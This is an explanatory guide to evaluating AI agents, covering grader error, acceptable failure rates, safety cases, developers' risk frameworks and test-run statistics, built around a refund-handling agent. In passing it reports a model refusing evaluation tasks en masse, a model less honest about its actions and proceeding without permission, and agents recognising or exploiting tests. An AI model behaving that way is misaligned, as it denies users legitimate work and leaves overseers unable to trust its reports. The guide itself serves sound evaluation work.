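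In about 30% of one model's trajectories, which were around 800 messages long, almost all of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted these refusals as answers, and it called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusals counted as failed attempts in the pass rate, which may therefore have understated the model's ability. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

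Reviewers need a complete record to judge whether a run was graded correctly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the agent's work. Without them, a reviewer may see that the grader failed a correct refund but not that it checked the refund against the wrong order.

Simple searches can also find faults in the environment. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a text search for "command not found" errors. If an agent fails because its environment lacks a program it should have had, the failure provides little evidence about the agent. The paper also provides model-based searches for refusals and signs that an agent suspects it is in a test.

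*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI uses models to choose which trajectories people should check when there are too many to read. CAISI first deliberately tells the models to flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People then check the flagged runs, refine the instructions and save their labels for later tests. CAISI also compares several models, because their disagreements help it find unclear rules. The models became more reliable when CAISI told them whether the agent had passed and what the intended solution was.

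Even a careful reader can miss a fault that lies outside the trajectory. Shao and colleagues built a probe in which an agent had to work out which variables in a data set caused which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A solution that assumed this order could score 0.639 instead of 0.018. Its code looked normal, so a reviewer could spot the shortcut only by knowing how the program generated the data.

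### Can the grader catch known bad runs?

A grader that passes every good run may pass everything, so a team also needs bad runs with labels it trusts. It can make one by adding a single fault to a good run. If the grader misses the fault, the team knows which criterion to fix.

| Bad run for the shop's graders | Rule that the agent breaks |
|---|---|
| The agent verifies one customer and pays another | Payment requires a successful check on the same customer |
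| The identity check fails, but the agent pays anyway | Payment requires a successful check |
| The agent pays $70 twice on the coffee-machine order | Refunds on one order may not exceed $100 in total |
| The agent gives the customer's address before the identity check | The agent may not reveal order details before the check |
| The payment fails, but the agent says it succeeded | The agent must not make false statements |

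The set should also contain real failures, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Good and bad runs shouldn't differ in irrelevant ways, such as length. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 labelled runs for testing model graders. In office-software tasks, successful runs tend to be shorter than failed ones, so the researchers included long successes and short failures. Otherwise a grader could have scored well by favouring short runs.

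Shi and colleagues found that models graded better when they could use tools to inspect the environment. Their F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, rose by an average of 0.13 but still averaged only 0.72 out of 1. The researchers tested tool use with only two models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and newer models may do better.

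In a more recent test by Peng and colleagues, three models answered the experts' questions about the same 60 decisions. The table compares the models' verdicts with those of the expert majority for the 40 decisions where the agent should have stopped. A bad report here is one that relied on invalid evidence.

| Grader | Bad reports it flagged | Acceptable reports it cleared | Share of all reports it called bad |
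|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 50% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% | 73% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 77% | 30% |
| Expert majority | – | – | 45% |

Depending on the grader, a team would have concluded that 30% or 72% of the reports were bad. GPT-6 Astra often flagged agents that had computed a forbidden result but hadn't relied on it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most of the bad reports. All three models agreed on 34 of the 60 decisions, and their shared verdict matched the experts' in 88% of those. Peng and colleagues consider this good enough for deciding which reports people should read, but not for estimating the overall share of bad reports.

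To reduce such errors, Anthropic suggests using a separate model grader for each criterion, writing a structured rubric, and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence for a verdict. The team should then compare the new verdicts with those of experts, on runs it hasn't used to improve the instructions.

### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

If a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can estimate the true pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. Let q be the true share of good runs. Good runs contribute q × sensitivity to the observed pass rate, and wrongly passed bad runs contribute (1 − q) × (1 − specificity). Therefore:

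observed = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain q gives:

observed = q × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for q gives the correction:

q = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose the shop's model grader passes 90% of runs. In tests on labelled runs, it passed 98% of the good ones and failed 70% of the bad ones. The estimated true pass rate is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60/0.68, or 88.2%.

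The correction is less than two percentage points, but the grader makes more errors than that suggests. Of 1,000 runs, about 882 are good and 118 are bad. The grader passes about 865 of the good runs and 35 of the bad ones, so 3.9% of its passes are bad runs. It also wrongly fails about 18 good runs, which partly offsets the wrong passes in the overall pass rate. The formula corrects that rate but doesn't identify which passes are wrong.

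The same method works for any yes-or-no judgment. It changes the estimates of the three model graders in DMAIC-Bench from 72%, 52% and 30% to about 45% each, which matches the experts' figure. The figures had to match because the graders' error rates came from the same 40 decisions, so the match isn't independent evidence that the method works. Peng and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates on a labelled sample before applying the correction to a larger set.

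The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the denominator is 0.16, so a change of 3 points in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by about 19 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. A corrected rate above 100% or below 0% means the error rates don't fit the new runs, perhaps only because of chance in a small sample.

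The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors as often on new runs as on the labelled ones, which could easily be false if the labelled bad runs were too obvious. Suppose the shop's grader caught 70% of the invented failures but catches only 40% of real ones. With the same observed pass rate of 90%, the true pass rate would be (0.90 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.40 − 1) = 78.9%, and 14% of the passes would be bad runs. This is another reason to use a model grader only for criteria that code can't check.

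## What justifies the failure rate a team accepts?

Once the shop has corrected its pass rate for grader error, it knows roughly how often the agent fails. It still has to decide what failure rate to accept, and testing can't determine that. Whether wrong payments in 0.4% of requests are acceptable depends on how much each wrong payment costs, who bears the cost, and what the shop gains from using the agent.

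Older industries have long faced this question. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated level of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

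### From a possible harm to a number

To turn "the agent might pay the wrong person" into a percentage, the shop needs to know how many requests it expects, how much it loses on each wrong refund, and how much it is willing to lose in total. Suppose it expects 10,000 requests a month and loses $60 per wrong refund, and the manager responsible for refunds will tolerate a loss of $3,000 a month. If N is the number of requests, c the cost of each wrong refund and L the tolerated loss, then:

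highest acceptable rate = L / (N × c) = 3,000 / (10,000 × 60) = 0.005

The shop can therefore accept 50 wrong refunds a month, or 0.5% of requests.

People can disagree about every input to this calculation. The $60 covers only the payment. If staff also spend $15 worth of time investigating each case, the limit falls to 40 wrong refunds, or 0.4%. The $3,000 is a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone setting such a figure has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and decide how to treat uncertainty. An agent that saves the shop $20,000 a month in staff time could justify a larger loss than one that saves $2,000. As with any threshold, the team should set the figure before it sees the results.

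A limit on losses can also permit conduct that the shop would never approve. If one caller in 100 is an impostor, as before, an agent that skips the identity check in half its runs would make about 50 wrong refunds a month, which is within the limit. But fraudsters learn which shops are easy targets. If impostors came to make up one caller in ten, the same agent would make about 500 wrong refunds and lose $30,000 a month. The shop therefore needs either a much tighter limit on unchecked refunds than its current losses suggest, or a refund tool that blocks them.

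An average also doesn't show whether errors happen together. An agent might make no wrong refunds in most months but have a 1-in-20 chance each month of developing a fault that causes 1,000 of them. It would average 50 a month, the most the limit allows, but a month with the fault would cost $60,000. This pattern is plausible because every conversation uses the same model and instructions, so a trick that works on the agent once will probably work again. The shop could limit the damage by pausing the agent whenever a day's refunds exceed a set total.

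### Comparisons and conventions

Some teams skip this calculation and require the agent to do at least as well as the people it replaces. That standard is hard to apply because few employers know how often their staff make mistakes. Suppose the shop's records show 20 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests handled by staff, or 0.2%, while the agent makes errors in 0.5% of its test runs. The agent looks worse, but the records include only the errors that someone noticed, and an impostor who gets a refund won't report it. If the shop noticed one error in four, its staff made 80, or 0.8%, and the agent is better. To compare them properly, the shop would have to audit a sample of past refunds using the criteria it applies to the agent.

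Even a well-measured human error rate may be the wrong target. Copies of an agent may all make the same mistake, whereas employees tend to make different ones. An agent with the same error rate as the staff can also do more harm in total if it handles more requests. If instant refunds attracted 30,000 requests a month, an error rate of 0.5% would mean 150 wrong refunds and a loss of $9,000. If the staff were badly trained, matching their error rate would also preserve a poor standard.

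Another common rule is that a new version must be no worse than the last. This rule is good at catching declines. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The new model was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission.

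This rule works only if the last version was good enough. Small declines can also add up. If a team ignores any increase of up to 0.1 percentage points because it could be noise, the error rate could rise from 0.5% to 1.0% over five releases without any release failing the comparison. The team should compare each version with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor. It also needs to reconsider the limit when the agent becomes more capable or gains new tools, as AISI's experience with open internet access shows.

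Convention is the weakest justification for a failure rate. With a conventional 95% pass rate, the shop would lose $30,000 a month if the other 5% were wrong refunds, ten times what it will tolerate. A borrowed figure can also be too strict. If the shop adopted aviation's figure and allowed one error in a billion requests, it would expect a wrong refund about once every 8,300 years, and it would waste a lot of money trying to reach that rate. The figure suits aircraft because it reflects what is at stake in an hour of flight. A team can start from a conventional figure, but it should work out how many failures the figure allows and what they would cost.

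### When should a team stop improving?

A team that meets its limit may still have reason to reduce the risk further. Koessler and colleagues list several other grounds for accepting a risk, including that it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, a team keeps reducing the risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose the agent makes 50 wrong refunds a month. Adding a second identity question would cost $500 a month and prevent 30 of them, saving $1,800. ALARP requires this change even though the loss limit doesn't. Having a person approve every refund would then prevent the remaining 20, but it would cost $15,000 a month to save $1,200, so the shop can reasonably accept a failure rate of 0.2%.

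But ALARP sets no upper limit, so a team could use it to defend a dangerous agent by arguing that every improvement is too expensive. The people making that argument are often the ones who would have to pay. Adding a fixed limit solves this problem. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the cost of further precautions can matter. The shop could likewise refuse to launch if the failure rate is above 0.5%, and below that make every improvement whose benefits justify its cost.

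Reducing one kind of failure can increase another. A second identity question would stop some impostors, but it would also stop honest customers who had forgotten the answer, and staff would have to handle their claims. AWS's guidance for product teams, *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, recommends mapping such conflicts, considering limits for each measure, and recording the reasons for the choice. If staff can handle 500 unnecessary handovers a month, the shop can set a 5% limit on them.

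### Why does a privacy breach need its own limit?

The formula produces the wrong answer when the agent gives an impostor another customer's home address. If the shop priced each disclosure at $60 in compensation, the formula would allow 50 a month. Most disclosures might do little harm, but one to a violent former partner could get that customer killed, so the average describes neither case. The shop also can't take the address back, and the person harmed is a customer who never agreed to the risk.

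thezvi draws a similar line for damage caused by AI training. He would accept some expected damage if it were well within the developer's ability to pay and the developer did pay. He regards potentially unbounded damage as a very different situation. The wrong refunds meet his conditions because the shop bears a loss it can afford. The disclosure doesn't.

The shop can instead treat any disclosure as the event to prevent, and decide how likely it will allow that event to be. Suppose it accepts at most a 5% chance of one or more disclosures in a year. It handles 120,000 requests a year. If p is the chance of a disclosure in each request, and the requests are independent, then:

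1 − (1 − p)^120,000 ≤ 0.05

This gives a p of about 0.00000043, or one disclosure in 2.3 million requests, which is almost 12,000 times stricter than the limit on wrong refunds. The 5% is still a value judgment, but it concerns the right event. The shop could set an even stricter limit for customers who have asked it to keep their address private, since they may need more protection. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits where vulnerable people are at risk, such as in schools and hospitals.

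The shop now has three severity classes, each with its own limit.

| Severity class | Example | Reason for the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent hands over a claim it could have settled | Staff can absorb 500 a month | 5% of requests |
| Moderate | The agent pays the wrong person | The shop will tolerate a loss of $3,000 a month | 0.5% of requests |
| Severe | The agent reveals another customer's data | The shop accepts a 5% chance of any disclosure in a year | 1 in 2.3 million requests |

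The agent must meet all three limits, so a low rate of wrong refunds can't make up for a disclosure.

The shop can't run enough tests to demonstrate a rate as low as 1 in 2.3 million, so it has to rely partly on the system's design. Suppose an impostor asks for a customer's data in 1% of requests, and the agent discloses it in 1 of 1,000 such attempts. The disclosure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is about 23 times too high. The shop could also make the lookup tool hide personal details until the identity check succeeds. If this safeguard failed in only 1 of 25 cases where the agent also failed, the rate would fall to 1 in 2.5 million, just within the limit.

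But the two protections may fail together. An impostor with stolen details could pass the identity check. The tool would then release the address, and the agent would have no reason to withhold it. If the tool failed every time the agent did, the rate would go back to 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one disclosure in a year would be about 70%.

A better solution is to remove addresses from the lookup tool, because the agent doesn't need them to issue a refund. This turns the limit into a design rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a rule from safety work: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can check a design against this kind of rule without estimating a very small probability.

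### How do exposure, reversibility and human review change the limit?

The limit on wrong refunds applies only to the conditions the shop assumed. If it can recover some of the money, or a person stops some of the wrong payments, the agent can make more errors for the same loss. Let h be the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer stops, and r the share of the remaining ones that the shop recovers. The limit becomes:

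highest acceptable rate = L / (N × c × (1 − h) × (1 − r))

| Change to the original conditions | Limit on wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Requests double to 20,000 a month | 0.25% |
| The shop tries the agent on only 1,000 requests a month | 5% |
| The shop delays payments and cancels half of the wrong ones in time | 1% |
| A person reviews every refund and stops 80% of the wrong ones | 2.5% |

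A small trial can therefore use an agent that isn't ready for full service. But an agent with a 5% error rate would have to cut it to 0.5% before the shop could give it all 10,000 requests.

Human review is the least reliable of these adjustments because reviewers who approve hundreds of correct refunds may start to assume the next one is correct too. If the agent made errors in 2.5% of requests and reviewers stopped only 40% of them, 150 of the 250 wrong refunds would get through and cost $9,000, three times the limit. The shop should plant errors among real requests to measure what share reviewers catch. Review can also prevent a disclosure, but only if the reviewer checks the message before the agent sends it.

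### The safety case

Meeting these limits in tests doesn't prove that the agent is safe to launch, because the tests may have left out a danger or the conditions may change. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide what risk is unacceptable before a safety case can be made.

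The refund agent's safety case might start with the claim that the agent is safe enough to handle up to 10,000 refund requests a month in the shop's chat. Four smaller claims would support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds will cost no more than $3,000 a month | The error rate in tests, corrected for grader error, is below 0.5%; the refund tool blocks payments until the identity check succeeds | Impostors become more common or start using stolen details |
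| The chance of revealing a customer's data in a year is below 5% | The lookup tool returns no personal details; testers posing as impostors obtained none | An engineer adds personal details to the tool |
| A repeated error will not continue for long | The system pauses at a daily refund limit; staff check a sample of runs every week | Staff stop checking, or raise the daily limit |
| The test results apply to the agent that customers will use | The model, prompt and tools are the same | The supplier updates the model |

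The second claim has the strongest support because the agent can't reveal an address it never receives. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this type of argument, "total inability to cause a catastrophe", as one of four categories that a developer could use for advanced AI. The first claim depends more on how the agent behaves, so the shop has less reason to trust that claim under new conditions.

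The shop can also use the table to decide when to reopen the case. If the supplier updates the model, the fourth claim no longer holds, and the shop can't rely on its old error rate until it has tested the agent again. A pass rate alone wouldn't show that the agent needs retesting. But a safety case covers only the dangers its author lists, and an author who wants to launch may not look very hard for others.

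### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using safety cases while a model is still in training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, so an agent with tools can do damage long before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

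The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would penalise models for exploiting their test environments, attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress. The system would automatically pause the run if an urgent alert went unanswered.

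The people who write a safety case may overlook problems, so OpenAI also proposes having a different member of the team write a dissent, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dissenter would look for holes in the safety case and independently estimate the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run.

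The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. The company had also concluded that frontier training should run without live internet access.

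thezvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries about the reliance on listing risks. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, as the shop does with blocked refunds.

The dissent and the vetoes are sensible because they don't leave the decision to the people who want the run to continue. But leaders also need to agree on how much risk would justify a veto. Otherwise, two of them could accept every fact in a safety case and still reach opposite decisions.

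### Do frontier developers say how much risk they accept?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, compared twelve developers' published safety frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

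The assessment used 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This ceiling was 51% overall but varied greatly between areas.

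| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the others below 10%.

Most companies described outcomes they wanted to prevent, but none paired a level of severity with a probability it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't state what chance of such a harm it would accept. None of the companies gave a firm figure for how well its safeguards had to work either, although they could measure this. For example, none set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are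 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Some frameworks relied on comparisons with competitors. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. OpenAI's had a similar clause. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every developer follows it, each can point to another's low standard to justify its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

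These scores measure what the companies published, so a careful company with a brief document could score below a careless one with a detailed document. The criteria were deliberately ambitious and came from an earlier framework co-written by Campos, one of the assessors. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Some of the documents are now out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August.

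### Can anyone put a number on a rare catastrophe?

Developers criticised for stating no probabilities can reasonably reply that they lack the data. The shop can estimate its rate of wrong refunds from the thousands of requests it can observe, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle, but they describe current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable and add that a numerical limit could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that a complete model of the risks would be extremely difficult to build, and suggests starting with a few defined scenarios.

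Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Evaluators can test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack more easily than they can estimate how many attacks it would cause.

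A capability threshold only determines when the developer should add safeguards. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify a limit. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders approve or reject them.

Capability can also be hard to measure. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, describes a later proposal by OpenAI's leaders to require developers to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify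 OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it will accept. An unstated tolerance is harder for outsiders to challenge, and they are less likely to notice if the developer later relaxes it. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company states how much risk it accepts, uses that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to determine which safety measures are adequate. The compromise would let others see the reasoning and correct it as the evidence improved, though it would not make the risk estimates accurate.

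The assessment partly supports both sides. The peer ceiling for analysing risks was only 28%, which suggests that no developer has found a good method yet. But the difficulty of estimating probabilities can't excuse all the low scores. Almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input about how much risk to accept, and asking for advice doesn't require an estimate. A developer also doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to publish the highest jailbreak success rate at which it would still release a model.

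## How many test runs are needed to show that the standard is met?

The shop will accept wrong refunds in at most 0.5% of requests, a limit based on the losses it can tolerate. An agent that made wrong refunds in 1% of requests, twice the limit, would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 test runs without one. The shop needs enough runs to make that unlikely, and the runs have to resemble the work it will give the agent.

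### Why do repeated runs differ?

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely token, so every run of a task should be identical. In practice runs still differ, because small rounding errors vary with conditions such as how many other requests the server is handling.

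Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary when the test is repeated. They tested three models with two kinds of scaffolding at two temperatures, and ran each combination on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The score of a single combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between rounds. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation.

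In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then continued "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

This matters for any team that requires a new version to be no worse than the last. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine rounds of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

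### One success or every success?

Evaluators summarize repeated runs in two ways. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability s, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

An agent that passes 75% of its runs has a 42% chance of passing three in a row (pass^3), but a 98% chance of passing at least one of three (pass@3). Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent, such as those that deal with customers.

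One success in several attempts is enough only if someone can recognize it and discard the rest. A programmer can test five proposed fixes and keep the one that works, but a shop whose agent pays refunds can't discard the wrong ones. The shop should therefore use pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Someone assessing whether an attacker could misuse an agent should use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because an attacker can usually try again.

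A team that has recorded m runs of a task, with c successes, can estimate both figures by counting sets of runs. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose the agent passes 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of those ten runs. All three succeed in 35 of these sets, so pass^3 is 29%, and at least one succeeds in 119, so pass@3 is 99%. Cubing the observed 70% would give 34% for pass^3, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. Counting the sets avoids that bias, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for pass@k.

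### How many clean runs support a limit?

Call a run clean if it contains no wrong refund. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The shop wants this chance to be at most 5% for an agent at the limit:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. A 0.5% limit needs 598 clean runs. The shop can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%. This means that an agent with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing all 598 runs cleanly, not that this agent has a 95% probability of being good enough.

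The test also often rejects good agents. An agent that makes wrong refunds in only 0.2% of requests has a 30% chance of completing 598 clean runs. The shop can reject fewer of these agents by allowing one or two failures, but it then needs more runs to keep the same protection against bad agents.

| Wrong refunds allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
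|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 54% | 87% |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates systems trained by reinforcement learning, gives the equivalent numbers for a looser standard. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 5%, a team needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, or 105 if two fail.

All these numbers hold only if the grader is perfect. If the shop's grader caught only 70% of wrong refunds, the shop would need 855 runs with no failure reported instead of 598.

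Very low limits require an impractical number of test runs. Showing that an agent meets a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, as many requests as the shop handles in two and a half years. The shop's limit on revealing customers' data is 1 in 2.3 million, which would take about 7 million such runs.

The shop could save runs by testing only the dangerous requests. If impostors make 1% of requests and nobody else can cause a disclosure, a limit of 1 in 100,000 overall allows one disclosure in 1,000 impostor attempts, and about 3,000 clean runs would support that. The limit of 1 in 2.3 million would still need about 70,000 such runs. Both figures depend on the assumed share of impostors, which the test doesn't measure. Removing addresses from the lookup tool would support the claim much more strongly, and a few tests can confirm that the tool no longer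 returns them.

### When 600 runs count as 20

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the shop writes 20 tasks and runs each of them 30 times. The agent always mishandles one kind of request, which makes up 0.5% of real traffic, and handles everything else correctly. There is a 90% chance (0.995^20) that none of the 20 tasks is of that kind, in which case all 600 runs would be clean. The shop intended an agent at the limit to have only a 5% chance of producing that result.

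Real agents are rarely so predictable, but their failures do cluster by task. One of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested passed 34.4% of its runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and fewer than 1% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. It nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others, so a fifth attempt at the same task often added little information.

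Survey statisticians use a rough formula for how much clustered observations are worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar the results within a task are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. With 20 tasks, 30 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the shop's 600 runs give about as much information as 39 independent runs. With ρ = 1, they give as much as 20.

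To support its limit, the shop should therefore test many different requests once each. It can repeat a smaller set to find out how consistent the agent is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agent rankings and release decisions vary with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

### The tasks tested and the wider class

A pass rate can describe the agent's performance on the tasks in the test, or estimate its performance on all tasks of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two estimates may be the same number, but generalized accuracy is less certain because a different selection of tasks might have given a different result.

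Suppose a test has T tasks with K runs each. Let B be the variance of the success rate between tasks, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. If the tasks are a random sample of their class, the standard errors are:

benchmark accuracy: √(W / TK)

generalized accuracy: √(B / T + W / TK)

Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the terms that contain K. For example, suppose the agent always passes half of the tasks and passes each of the others 50% of the time. Its average pass rate is 75%, B is 0.0625 and W is 0.125. The table gives the 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

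| Test plan | Total runs | Margin for the tasks tested | Margin for the wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 500 | ±3.1 | ±7.6 |
| 50 tasks, 100 runs each | 5,000 | ±1.0 | ±7.0 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | ±3.1 | ±3.8 |

Running the same 50 tasks ten times as often barely improves the estimate for the wider class of tasks. Spreading the original 500 runs over 500 tasks halves the margin of error without adding runs, but someone has to write the extra tasks.

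Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three sets of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company choosing a model for its own customers could therefore give too much weight to a higher benchmark score.

The researchers recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the AI models. It usually gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it needs more assumptions about the data. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. For example, the AI models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, one using small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments were logically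 valid. Their answers to any one question were more consistent in the table group, but the differences between questions were larger, so an evaluator would learn more there from new questions than from repeats.

### What if real use is different?

Generalized accuracy covers tasks similar to those in the test, and customers may ask for something else. The share of impostors may also rise, which can push an agent's error rate far above the shop's limit even if the agent met that limit in tests. The shop should therefore measure error rates separately for honest customers and impostors, so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. It can also take test requests from past conversations, which will at least have the wording and confusion of real ones.

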